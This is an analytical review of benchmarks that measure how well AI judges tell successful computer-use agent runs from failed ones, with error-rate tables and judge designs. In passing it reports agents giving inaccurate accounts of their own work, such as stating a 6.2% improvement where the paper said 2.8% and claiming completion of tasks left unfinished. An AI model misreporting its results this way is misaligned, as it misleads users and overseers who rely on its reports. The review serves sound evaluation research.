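Rosset and colleagues highlight false positive rates of at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge and 22% for WebJudge, but those judges ran on older models. With GPT-5.2, the rates on the in-house runs fall to 10% and 7%, respectively. The rates of missed successes rise from 24% to 44% and from 33% to 57%, so much of the change comes from stricter judging. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier's advantage comes from its design.

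That conclusion is well supported for WebJudge. The newer model lowered its balanced accuracy slightly, from 72.5% to 68% on the in-house runs and from 74% to 72.5% on the contracted ones. The evidence is less clear for WebVoyager's judge. On the contracted runs, GPT-5.2 raised its balanced accuracy from 64% to 77%, close to the Universal Verifier's 80.5%. That set has so few successes that chance could explain the remaining difference in balanced accuracy. The Universal Verifier still accepts far fewer failures, which matters most for filtering.

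Running the verifier on older models gives a cleaner test. Rosset and colleagues did this on the in-house runs:

| Model in the Universal Verifier | False positive rate | Missed successes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 15% | 25% | 0.59 |
| o3 | 7% | 20% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 5% | 21% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 15% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 28% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 21% | 0.70 |

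With GPT-4o, the verifier accepts 36% of failed runs and rejects 12% of successful ones, compared with 45% and 24% for WebVoyager's judge on the same model. With o4-mini, the verifier also makes fewer errors of both kinds than WebJudge. The design therefore helps, at least on the runs used to develop it, but the GPT-4o result shows that it doesn't bring the false positive rate near zero on its own.

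Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.4 accepted 4 of the 59 failures as successes and GPT-5.2 accepted none, but GPT-5.4 missed fewer successes and had a slightly higher kappa. GPT-5.2's results varied between runs of the experiment. In the main comparison, its kappa was 0.64 and it missed 32% of successes.

The verifier's lead is smaller on process labels. On the contracted runs, its kappa with people was 0.43, against 0.40 for WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2, even though that judge gives only a single verdict on success. The gap was wider on the in-house runs, at 0.59 against 0.34.

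#### WebJudge's two sets of error rates

The error rates of WebJudge with o4-mini on Online-Mind2Web tasks differ between the two papers. Measured against the annotators' labels in *An Illusion of Progress?*, it accepted about 9% of failures and rejected about 23% of successes. Against the labels in CUAVerifierBench, it accepted 40% of failures and rejected 12% of successes.

A stricter definition of success would have this effect, because when annotators relabel a borderline run from success to failure, a judge that accepted it gains a false positive and one that rejected it loses a false negative. The contracted annotators relabelled many such runs, but that explains at most about 10 points of WebJudge's 40%, so the agent and the labelling guidelines probably matter too.

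The 40% figure may also overstate how often WebJudge accepts Fara-7B's failed runs in general. WebJudge accepted 32.2% of the 298 Online-Mind2Web runs by Fara-7B that Rosset and colleagues scored. A judge that accepts 40% of failures and a larger share of successes would accept at least 40% of any large set of runs. The 106 runs may therefore have been unusually difficult for WebJudge to judge, or its settings may have differed between the two tests.

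#### Scores on WebVoyager's tasks

Success rates on WebVoyager's tasks depend heavily on the judge. The benchmark's GPT-4o judge accepted 74.6% of Fara-7B's runs, while the Universal Verifier accepted 37.9%. For an agent based on GPT-5, the acceptance rates were 90.6% and 71.0%, respectively.

Neither judge's figure is the true success rate. Correcting both with the error rates from the contracted runs puts Fara-7B's success rate at 52% using WebVoyager's judge and 49% using the verifier. The agreement is encouraging, but the same correction puts the GPT-5 agent's success rate above 100% with either judge. The recalls used in the correction come from only 17 successes by a weaker agent on other tasks, and they evidently don't apply to the GPT-5 agent. Published success rates for strong agents can't be corrected reliably until someone labels a sample of those agents' runs.

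### Later judges on AgentRewardBench

No judge on AgentRewardBench had a precision above 70% in April 2025, but several have since. In 2026, Wan and colleagues collected scores for later judges, running some themselves and taking the results for WebJudge and World-State-Model from earlier papers. World-State-Model is a 7-billion-parameter judge from SEAgent, a project on self-improving agents. The table adds the 2025 GPT-4o judge for comparison, and its false positive rates are again calculated from the other figures.

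| Judge | Model | Precision | Success recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% | 60.4% | 4% |
| WebJudge-7B | Trained 7B model and o4-mini | 75.7% | 58.0% | 65.6% | 7% |
| CUAJudge | GPT-5-mini | 75.2% | 53.6% | 62.6% | 6% |
| SeekJudge | SeekJudge-9B | 74.2% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 10% |
| OS-Themis | Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.1% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 6% |
| World-State-Model | WSM-7B | 71.2% | 72.2% | 71.7% | 11% |
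| Lù and colleagues' judge, tree | GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 75.9% | 13% |
| SeekJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B, not trained for judging | 46.3% | 90.1% | 61.2% | 38% |

Most of the gain in precision came from rejecting more runs. WebJudge with o4-mini, which *An Illusion of Progress?* describes as overly conservative, has almost the same false positive rate as the checkers but misses even more successes. Its estimates of agents' success rates had an average error of 10.5 points, compared with 9.8 for the checkers and 8.1 for the GPT-4o judge, which is much less precise. WebJudge-7B was less strict, and its average error was 6.0 points.

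WebJudge may miss some successes because it defines success differently from AgentRewardBench's experts. Its general-purpose prompt tells it to fail any agent that loops without making progress, while the experts record loops separately and can still label a run that contains them a success. More than half of the benchmark's runs contain loops.

SeekJudge-9B has the highest F1 in the table, and Wan and colleagues emphasise that it beats the checkers by 9.5 points. Their comparison omits the 2025 GPT-4o judge, which had an F1 of 75.9%. SeekJudge-9B's F1 changed by less than a point when they fitted its final scoring step to other runs, so the two judges are effectively tied. SeekJudge-9B accepts fewer failures than the GPT-4o judge but misses more successes, and its balanced accuracy of about 85% is no higher. Its main advantage is that it achieves this with 9 billion parameters, at a much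 lower cost than a large commercial model.

SeekJudge also returns a continuous score, so a developer can choose how strict a threshold to set. On AgentRewardBench, a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure 93.5% of the time. With the threshold set to match CUAJudge's false positive rate, SeekJudge-9B identifies 70% of the successes, compared with 54% for CUAJudge. A team that cares mainly about clean training data could raise the threshold further.

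These comparisons don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do on AgentRewardBench. The newest commercial model in Wan and colleagues' table for this dataset is GPT-5-mini, and they report results for Codex with GPT-5.5 only on other datasets. On CUAVerifierBench, the newest model Rosset and colleagues tested is GPT-5.4, which they tested only on the in-house runs.

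## Error rates on desktop, mobile and mixed tasks

The published results for web judges compare systems that differ in both model and design, whereas *OSReward* varies only the model. Sun and colleagues gave 27 general-purpose models the same prompt and the same evidence from each run: the agent's reasoning and actions at every step, plus the last five screenshots, with a red circle marking each click. The models had no tools and no task-specific criteria. The comparison leaves out specialised judges such as OS-Themis because they need their own input formats, so the scores don't show how well a model could do in a system designed around it.

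These are the July 2026 results for eleven of the judges:

| Judge | Accuracy | Success recall | Failure recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.5% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 90.2% | 86.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.8% | 95.2% | 78.6% |
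| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 80.9% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% |

The newest of the 27 judges date from spring 2026, and nobody seems to have published *OSReward* scores for later models.

Among OpenAI's models, accuracy rose from 81.0% with GPT-4o to 87.4% with GPT-5, then largely levelled off, reaching 89.5% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5 comes from accepting more of the successes, since it rejects no more of the failures.

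The best open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 (85.9%) and Qwen3.5-397B, are within four points of the top score. Among the smaller ones, size predicts scores poorly. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 77.1%, ahead of both the 30-billion-parameter version and the 235-billion-parameter one (74.0%).

### Which way the judges err

Most of the judges are lenient. On average, the 27 judges accept 23% of the failed runs and reject 7% of the successful ones. Only four err towards strictness: GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and, narrowly, GPT-5.

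Sun and colleagues report that wrongful acceptances outnumber wrongful rejections by three to one across the judges, and by about two to one for the strongest. The published recalls agree with the second figure, giving about 206 wrongful acceptances and 107 wrongful rejections for the top three judges combined. For all 27 judges, however, the recalls give a ratio of about 4.4 to one, so the three-to-one figure may come from a smaller group.

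These ratios also depend on how many runs failed and how many succeeded. *OSReward* has 579 failures and 440 successes, so a judge that was equally likely to be wrong about either would still make 1.3 wrongful acceptances for every wrongful rejection. Claude Opus 4.8 is only slightly lenient, as it wrongly accepts 11% of failures and wrongly rejects 9% of successes.

A strong model sorted every incorrect verdict into six categories, and people checked its work. In two-thirds of all errors, the judges accepted a run that stopped short of the goal. Other wrongful acceptances involved an action on the wrong target or a mid-run error that left no trace on the final screens. The judges rejected successful runs because the agent took an unexpected route, made detours or ended on a screen that didn't clearly confirm success.

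Sun and colleagues also report that accepting incomplete tasks is every individual judge's most common error and makes up at least 48% of its mistakes. That can't be true of GPT-5.2, whose recalls imply about 45 wrongful acceptances of any kind and 119 wrongful rejections. Wrongful acceptances are therefore only 28% of its errors, and 47% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The claim may hold for the seven judges in the paper's chart of error types, but a developer using GPT-5.2 would lose good runs more often than they would accept bad ones.

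A judge's developer is a weak predictor of its leniency. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepts nearly every success and a fifth of the failures, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rejects a fifth of the successes. GPT-5 rejects 87.9% of failures, but GPT-5 nano, its smallest version, rejects only 71.1%. All seven Qwen models, however, are lenient.

GPT-5.2 was also stricter than GPT-4o and o4-mini when Rosset and colleagues tested web judges, so its strictness isn't limited to the *OSReward* prompt.

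GPT-4o's precision was about 70% on both *OSReward* and AgentRewardBench (in April 2025), but the figures match only because successes are more common on *OSReward*. If successes were as rare on *OSReward* as on AgentRewardBench, and GPT-4o's recall on successes and on failures stayed the same, its precision would be 53%.

Balanced accuracy, which gives a fairer comparison, was 85.0% on AgentRewardBench and 82.9% on *OSReward*. GPT-4o distinguished successes from failures about equally well on both sets but was much more lenient on *OSReward*, where it accepted 97% of successes and 31% of failures, compared with 83% and 13% on AgentRewardBench. Differences in tasks, agents or prompts could have caused the shift. So could the input, because the AgentRewardBench judge used the page's accessibility tree instead of screenshots.

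### OSReward-Hard

OSReward-Hard consists mostly of runs that annotators had disagreed on, and 198 of its 284 runs are failures. Sun and colleagues deliberately raised the share of failures to show how easily judges mistake failed runs for successes.

| Judge | Accuracy | Success recall | Failure recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
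| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3% | 72.1% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 58.5% | 91.9% | 43.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.6% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.5% | 47.7% | 64.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5 | 58.1% | 43.0% | 64.6% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% | 53.8% |
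| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 50.2% |

A judge that always answered "fail" would also score 69.7%, so accuracy favours strict judges here. GPT-5.2 ranks fifteenth on the full set and joint fourth on this one, but it accepts only 30% of the successes, and its balanced accuracy is no better than GPT-4o's.

The 27 judges have a mean accuracy of 52%, which Sun and colleagues describe as near chance. The judges' mean balanced accuracy is about 60%, which is still poor but well above the 50% that guessing would give.

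The set also doesn't separate the leading judges as clearly as the paper suggests. Claude Opus 4.8 leads Qwen3.5-397B by 11 points in accuracy but by less than 2 in balanced accuracy. Because the set has only 86 successes, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.8's balanced accuracy is about 64% to 76%.

The two judges would still differ greatly as filters. Claude Opus 4.8 rejects 138 of the 198 hard failures and Qwen3.5-397B rejects 87, so a team that wants clean training data would have good reason to prefer Claude Opus 4.8.

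Because OSReward-Hard is part of the full set, subtracting its results gives each judge's accuracy on the other 735 runs:

| Judge | Hard runs (284) | Other runs (735) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 92% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31% | 84% |

Outside the hard subset, GPT-4o is as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8. Nearly all of the nine-point gap between them on the full set comes from the hard runs, which make up 28% of the set. The gap would be smaller on a benchmark with a lower share of hard runs and larger on one with a higher share. The accuracy a developer can expect therefore depends heavily on how often their own agent produces hard runs.

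#### Weak judges or disputable runs?

A low score on runs that trained people disagreed about could mean that the judges are weak or that the runs have no clear answer. The labels are not arbitrary, though, because several judges reliably score above 50% in balanced accuracy, the level expected by chance.

The judges also wrongly accept failures more often than they wrongly reject successes. On average, they accept 78% of the hard successes and 59% of the hard failures. GPT-4o accepts 83% of the hard failures. Ambiguous cases would produce both kinds of error at similar rates, unless the annotators' standard of success was stricter than the judges'. However, all the judges received the main rules of that standard in their prompt.

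Most of the false successes that Sun and colleagues print as case studies can be settled by checking the facts. In one run, the task required the command `git status`, which never appears in the terminal. In another, the agent saved a spreadsheet whose formula returns zero although the source data are visibly nonzero. An agent on Yahoo Finance misread the value it was supposed to report. A case in which the agent presented a 2017 documentary as recently popular is more debatable. These cases fooled several judges, but they are only a few examples chosen for illustration.

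A human baseline would help to settle the question, but Sun and colleagues don't report one for this subset. Their three annotators initially split two to one on each disputed run, so at least one of them disagreed with the final label. Their average accuracy on disputed runs was therefore at most 67%, slightly below Claude Opus 4.8's 69.7% on the hard subset.

That comparison is unfair to the annotators. The team selected runs on which the annotators had disagreed, which over-represents their mistakes, although some of the hard runs were undisputed. New annotators would probably do better. An independent expert reached 80.9% on CUAStepBench, another set of difficult runs. Until an independent expert also labels OSReward-Hard, it is unclear how much of the 30-point shortfall a careful person could avoid.

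### Platforms and types of failure

In OSReward-Hard, the judges' average accuracy is lowest on Windows runs and highest on mobile runs. Mobile runs were also comparatively easy for Pan and colleagues' judges in 2024.

Run length may explain part of the difference, since the Windows agents could take up to 100 steps while mobile runs were usually much shorter. The mix of outcomes also matters, because lenient judges are less accurate when failures are common. The full benchmark has only 105 Windows runs, so the Windows result on the hard subset is based on at most 105 runs. Reporting recall separately for successes and failures on each platform would make the comparison more useful.

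The annotators also tagged each failed run with one or more causes:

- Reasoning and planning errors, such as splitting the task up wrongly, stopping too early or repeating the same actions.
- Action errors, where the agent has the right plan but clicks in the wrong place or presses the wrong key.
- Perception errors, where the agent misreads the screen or overlooks something on it, such as an error message.
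- Memory errors, where the agent loses track of something it learned earlier in the run.

Planning errors appear in 86% of the failed runs. Judges catch them more often than other types of error, probably because the faulty plan is written out in the agent's reasoning. Perception errors are the hardest to catch, followed by action errors. With both, the agent's own account can look correct, so that only the screenshots would reveal the problem.

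This may be another reason better agents are harder to judge, if they plan well and fail mainly by misreading a value or missing a click. *OSReward* doesn't compare judges' error rates across stronger and weaker agents, so it can't confirm this.

### Grading the successful runs

In OSReward-Multi, judges rate how well an agent carried out a task it completed. Humans rated all 440 successful runs for efficiency and all but one for alignment, which here means whether the agent avoided actions the user had not asked for. The score is the average of a judge's recall on the higher and lower ratings, so giving every run the same rating earns 50%.

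| Judge (July 2026) | Alignment | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.7% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.9% | 68.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.2% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47.6% | 71.4% |

Most of these judges do little better on alignment than a constant rating would. They tend to give the top rating whatever the agent did. Scores can fall below 50% because a judge that wrongly rejects a successful run gets no credit for its alignment rating of that run. Only 59 runs have the lower alignment rating, so each alignment score is uncertain by about six points either way. GPT-5.5's alignment score is the only one in the table clearly above 50%.

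On AgentRewardBench, GPT-4o made the opposite mistake and flagged most runs for side effects. It was asked whether side effects could follow, while Sun and colleagues asked whether the agent had caused any. The wording may determine how many runs a judge flags, but neither version produced useful flags.

Efficiency is easier to rate, perhaps because repeated and wasted steps are visible in the list of actions. Sun and colleagues also measured how often a judge ranks a better run above a worse one. Six of the seven judges they list did better on this measure than on the ratings, which suggests that some of their errors come from where they draw the line between ratings. The best ranking score, from GPT-5.5, was only 66.7%, where chance is 50%.

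### Open models on CUARewardBench

*CUARewardBench*, an earlier desktop test from October 2025, shows how much a judge's leniency depends on its prompt. It compared seven open-weight models as judges of 272 runs in Ubuntu applications. It left out commercial models because the team wanted judges that others could reproduce and run at scale.

Six of the models judged every run under two prompts. In one, from the ZeroGUI project, the judge has to describe each screenshot and then decide whether the task succeeded. In the other, the SE-WSM prompt, the judge also has to identify redundant steps and the first error, and suggest a correction.

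| Model | ZeroGUI prompt: success recall | ZeroGUI prompt: failure recall | SE-WSM prompt: success recall | SE-WSM prompt: failure recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 92.8% | 70.7% | 77.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.5% | 66.2% | 74.1% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.6% | 65.2% | 69.1% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.8% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 69.2% |
| GUI-OWL-32B | 78.4% | 63.2% | 71.2% | 75.2% |
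| GUI-OWL-7B | 71.9% | 65.6% | 76.8% | 63.2% |
| SE-WSM-7B | – | – | 20.1% | 91.0% |

GLM-4.5V was the most accurate model under both prompts, scoring 80.1% with the SE-WSM prompt and 82.0% with the other. It was much stricter with the SE-WSM prompt, which cut the failures it wrongly accepted from 39 to 22 but raised the successes it wrongly rejected from 10 to 32. Four other models also became stricter, while GUI-OWL-7B became slightly more lenient.

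*OSReward* tested all its judges with one prompt, so a model that looks lenient there might be balanced under a more demanding prompt. The models still differed widely on that one prompt, so a developer who changes models without changing the prompt should expect the balance of errors to shift.

GUI-OWL is a family of agents trained from Qwen2.5-VL to operate computers. The 7B version was a better judge than the model it was trained from, but the 32B version was about two points worse than its own base model under each prompt. *CUARewardBench* attributes the decline to weaker reasoning after the extra training. That may be right, but a two-point difference is about six runs, too few to rule out chance.

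SE-WSM-7B, which its developers trained specifically as a judge, rejected four out of five successful runs. On AgentRewardBench, which covers only web tasks, what appears to be the same model accepted 72% of successes and had a similar false positive rate (11%, compared with 9% here). The difference may be due to its training runs, which came only from Chrome tasks. It accepted 8 of the 16 successful Chrome runs here, but only 20 of the 123 successes in other applications.

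The difficulty of judging also varied between applications, and tasks that involved several applications were among the easiest. Even Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 32 of those 36 runs right with the ZeroGUI prompt, compared with 13 of 26 in LibreOffice Writer and 58% of all runs outside the multi-application group. Failures on longer workflows may be easier to spot because a whole part of the task is missing, while a failure in a word processor can be a few wrongly formatted letters. Each group has only about 16 to 36 runs, so smaller differences between applications could easily be due to chance.

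These figures come from the first version of the study. The abstract of the *CUARewardBench* paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives slightly different results for its voting method, including 88.0% precision instead of 89.8%. The scores for single models may therefore have changed too.

### Agreement with existing checkers

Sun and colleagues also tested their judges on agent runs from OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena, and compared the verdicts with those of each benchmark's own checkers. They treat 90% agreement as the level at which a judge could replace a checker. The best judges came close to 90% on AndroidWorld and within about six points of it on WebArena, but disagreed with the checkers on roughly a quarter of OSWorld's desktop tasks. Every judge did best on mobile tasks and worst on desktop tasks.

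These rates measure agreement with the checkers, which are often wrong. In the AgentRewardBench test set, the checkers accepted about 81 of 310 WebArena runs, of which 64 were real successes, and missed another 55 successes. They agreed with the experts on only 77% of the runs, so a perfect judge would also have agreed with the checkers on only 77%. This makes the newer judges' agreement of about 84% on other WebArena runs hard to interpret. That 84% is also barely higher than the 82.1% that Pan and colleagues reported for their judge in 2024, on runs by a much weaker agent.

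On OSWorld, 88% of the disagreements between judges and the checker, pooled over eight judges, were runs that the judge accepted and the checker rejected. Sun and colleagues see this as the same leniency they found with human labels, but checkers that reject valid solutions would produce the same pattern.

The checkers' error rate helps to separate the two explanations. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, 8 of the 57 OSWorld runs that the checkers had failed (14%) were really successes. The checkers passed most of the OSWorld runs that Sun and colleagues used, so the same error rate there would mean that they wrongly failed fewer than 7% of all runs. The 88% share implies that about 22% of all verdicts were acceptances of runs the checker had failed. Checker errors at the audited rate could therefore explain at most about a third of these acceptances, and the judges' leniency probably explains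 much of the rest. However, the audit covered different runs, and with so few of them the checkers' real error rate could be as high as 25%.

The published false positive rates, 20% for shorter OSWorld runs and 37% for longer ones, seem to be shares of all verdicts. If they were shares of failed runs, there would be too few wrongful acceptances to make up 88% of the errors. The judges must then have accepted more than 20% of the failed shorter runs and more than 37% of the failed longer ones.

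The checkers' verdicts may also depend on when they were run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed OSWorld, found that the benchmark changes over time. A disagreement on an old run may therefore reflect a task or checker that has since changed.

The share of runs that succeeded also affects the comparison between platforms. Most of the AndroidWorld runs succeeded, so even a very lenient judge would agree with the checkers fairly often. Most of the WebArena runs failed, and the untrained Qwen3.5-9B agreed with the checkers on them less often than a judge that rejected every run would have.

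## Why judges get trajectories wrong, and what reduces the errors

Most judges err by accepting failed runs. In AgentRewardBench, for example, one judge recorded a cereal purchase that never happened. Lù and colleagues describe three causes of such errors in the benchmark. A judge may trust the agent's account of a screen that shows something else, follow the agent's faulty reasoning, or misread the purpose of an action.

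These mistakes can be hard to spot. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, an agent researching an image-captioning model opened the right paper, whose abstract reports a 2.8% improvement on a caption-quality score, but told the user the improvement was 6.2%. In another, the agent made a reasoning error. Asked for the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest last name, it chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick, which is longer. The later steps followed from that choice, so a judge that checks only whether the steps fit together will find nothing wrong.

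Human annotators misread actions too. In a house-cleaning task, an agent filtered for weekly service on one platform but recommended a provider from another source, where nothing confirmed that the provider offered weekly cleaning. One of the CUAVerifierBench annotators at first counted the filter as meeting the requirement.

Judges can also miss failures that leave no trace at the end of the run, as Sun and colleagues show. In LibreCAD, a drawing program, an agent repeatedly failed to insert an image properly, but the final save succeeded and the faulty drawing passed for finished work. The *CUARewardBench* team examined 53 judging failures and lists weak visual reasoning and missing knowledge among the limits of the models it tested.

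Case studies can't establish why a judge went wrong. A judge that repeats an agent's false claim may have relied on the claim, or it may have misread the screenshot when checking the claim. Experiments that change the judge's input give better evidence.

### Removing parts of the input

Judges on *OSReward* usually see the agent's text and the last five screenshots. In July 2026, Sun and colleagues reran twelve of their judges with one part of this input removed or changed. They separately reran some judges on identical input at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that adds randomness to a model's answers.

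| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's reasoning and actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove only the reasoning | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Show the last three screenshots, or the first and last two | Under half a point | 5–7% |
| Remove the click markers | No loss | 5–7% |
| Rerun on the same input at temperature 0.7 | Little change | 6–9% |

The text matters far more than the choice of screenshots. Removing the text did several times more damage on web tasks, where the agent types search terms and form entries that the last few screenshots may not show. Changing which screenshots the judge saw altered no more verdicts than rerunning the judge did.

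Sun and colleagues attribute leniency to this reliance on text, because a judge that follows the agent's account will believe a confident claim of success. The experiment only partly supports that explanation. Because each verdict is either right or wrong, the published averages imply that removing all the text changed about 15% of verdicts from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right. When only the reasoning was removed, the figures were about 6.7% and 4.9%. The agent's reasoning therefore helped the judges slightly more often than it hurt them, though some of the changes in both directions are probably noise.

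If the agent's claims cause the leniency, judges should reject more failed runs once the claims are removed, even if they also reject more successes. A direct test would measure recall on failures, but the published results give only the change in accuracy, which combines the two effects.

If a judge labels the same 1,000 trajectories twice, 60 to 90 of the labels will differ, even though its overall accuracy barely changes. These differences average out in a benchmark score, but they matter when the verdicts are used as training labels, because training uses each label individually. GPT-5.5 changed the fewest verdicts in the rerun test, and the least consistent judge changed about one and a half times as many.

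More deliberation helps weak judges most. Turning on a "thinking" mode raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 2.8 points, while a higher thinking setting raised Claude Opus 4.6's by only 0.4. GPT-5.5 scored 89.0% at medium effort, 89.5% at high and 90.4% at the highest, which is above Claude Opus 4.8's 89.7% in the main results.

### Why extra screenshots can hurt

Sun and colleagues also varied the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen. Accuracy moved by two or three points with no clear trend. But Wan and colleagues found that extra screenshots made a judge worse.

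One experiment used 123 CUAStepBench runs whose outcome could be determined from a single screenshot, which Codex with GPT-5.5 helped identify. The judge, CUAJudge running on Qwen3-VL-8B, reads all the images at once. It always received the deciding screenshot, along with either other screenshots from the same run or noise images of the same size. As more real screenshots were added, its F1 fell from 68% to 61%. Noise images did not cause a similar drop, so the problem seems to be the competing content rather than the length of the input.

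The extra screenshots also made the judge more lenient. Precision fell from 56% to 45% while recall on successes rose slightly, which implies about 70% more trajectories wrongly accepted. Judges may therefore be lenient partly because they overlook decisive evidence among many plausible images, even when nothing in the agent's text misleads them.

The two results are compatible. In the *OSReward* experiment, an extra screenshot could both distract the judge and supply evidence that the other screenshots lacked, and the two effects may have cancelled out. Wan and colleagues supplied the decisive screenshot from the start, so extra screenshots could only distract the judge. They also tested one small model, and stronger judges may be less easily distracted.

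The number of screenshots should matter most on long runs. Sun and colleagues attribute the judges' poor results on long OSWorld runs to the fact that the last five screenshots often aren't enough to confirm that every part of the task was done. Sending more of the final screenshots would help only if they included the missing evidence, and an average over runs of all lengths could hide such a gain. Two recent designs are instead meant to select the screenshots that matter.

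### The Universal Verifier

The Universal Verifier, which had low false positive rates on web tasks but missed many successes, breaks a verdict into smaller questions and looks for evidence on each. Rosset and colleagues illustrate this approach with a task to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon.

1. A model writes a list of criteria, called a rubric, from the task alone. The example has three: identify the recommended face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to the final step but not beyond.
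2. A model scores each screenshot for its relevance to each criterion. One screenshot from the middle of the run scores 10 on the first criterion and 0 on the other two.
3. The program keeps the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, with a limit of five in the published cost example. Later screenshots win ties, since they are more likely to show the current state.
4. A model extracts the evidence in each selected screenshot that bears on the criterion.
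5. The program drops criteria that turned out not to apply. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if there are none, only one of the two criteria should count.
6. A model scores the rubric from the agent's actions alone, then again with the screenshots, which override the agent's claims. A difference between the two scores may reveal something the agent made up.
7. A separate check looks for side effects that the rubric did not anticipate, such as an unrequested item in the cart.
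8. A model gives the outcome verdict, and another step locates any failures and assigns them to one of 24 types.

A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls, mostly to score relevance. Many of the calls can run in parallel, and a smaller model can do the relevance scoring.

The steps are in this order because of problems with earlier versions. When one call both wrote and scored the rubric, the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. Other rubrics included requirements that the user had not set. For a task to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by the artists on Spotify, an early rubric required ticket details and links. Rubrics could also deduct points several times for one mistake. In the boy-band example, the current verifier deducts points for choosing the wrong singer but not for then looking up that singer's net worth correctly. This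 affects only the process score, because the user still gets the wrong answer.

#### Which parts help

Rosset and colleagues credit rubric design with about half of the improvement in kappa during development, though they call this evidence anecdotal. Elsewhere they attribute the verifier's advantage to how it handles screenshots. Their comparisons with older judges on the same model support the design as a whole, but they changed the rubric, the screenshot handling and the definition of success all at once. Removing one part at a time would show how much each contributes.

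Rosset and colleagues deleted all 2,000 or so lines of the verifier's prompts, kept its code, and had an AI research agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, write new prompts from the same general principles. Agreement with the in-house labels levelled off at a kappa of about 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the expert's version. The prompts' detailed wording therefore seems to matter a great deal, even when the sequence of steps stays the same. The expert had added broad rules, such as separating nitpicks from critical failures, while the agent mostly made small corrections for individual cases.

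The rubric may also cause the verifier's remaining instability. Rosset and colleagues attribute the variation in its kappa between identical runs to randomness in rubric generation. They suggest running the later scoring steps several times and taking the median score and the majority verdict. That would reduce noise in the scoring, but every repetition would still use the same rubric. Generating several rubrics would address the cause they identify, though it would take more compute.

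### Separating finding from reading

SeekJudge avoids the distraction problem by never showing a model more than two images at once. It gives four roles to the same underlying model:

- Condense compares the screenshots before and after each action and describes what changed.
- Ground identifies what each action hit, turning a click at a pair of coordinates into a click on a named button.
- Seek reads the resulting text timeline, decides what evidence is missing, and chooses a screenshot and a question about it.
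- Analyze answers that question from that one screenshot.

Seek and Analyze can repeat their exchange for up to eight rounds before Seek scores the run. The approach keeps the input short. At 52 images, SeekJudge's largest request is about 12,000 tokens, compared with 48,000 for OS-Themis and 80,000 for CUAJudge.

Wan and colleagues tested the parts separately, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as Seek and Gemini 3.0 Flash as Analyze. On CUAStepBench, the full system had an F1 of 74.9%. Removing the rounds of questions lowered it to 72.6%. Removing Condense as well lowered it to 67.1%, while removing Ground instead of Condense lowered it only to 72.3%. Condense's written record of what changed at each step therefore contributed more than the rounds of questions used to search for evidence. On 278 runs, the 2.3-point gain from the search could easily be due to chance.

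The published precision and recall imply these rates for SeekJudge and other judges on CUAStepBench in 2026:

| Judge | Model | Success recall | Failure recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 62% | 74% | 68% |
| OS-Themis | Qwen3-VL-8B | 52% | 77% | 64% |
| SeekJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 96% | 19% | 58% |
| SeekJudge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash | 90% | 45% | 67% |
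| SeekJudge | SeekJudge-9B | 81% | 60% | 70% |
| *OSReward* prompt | OS-Shepherd-9B | 63% | 76% | 70% |

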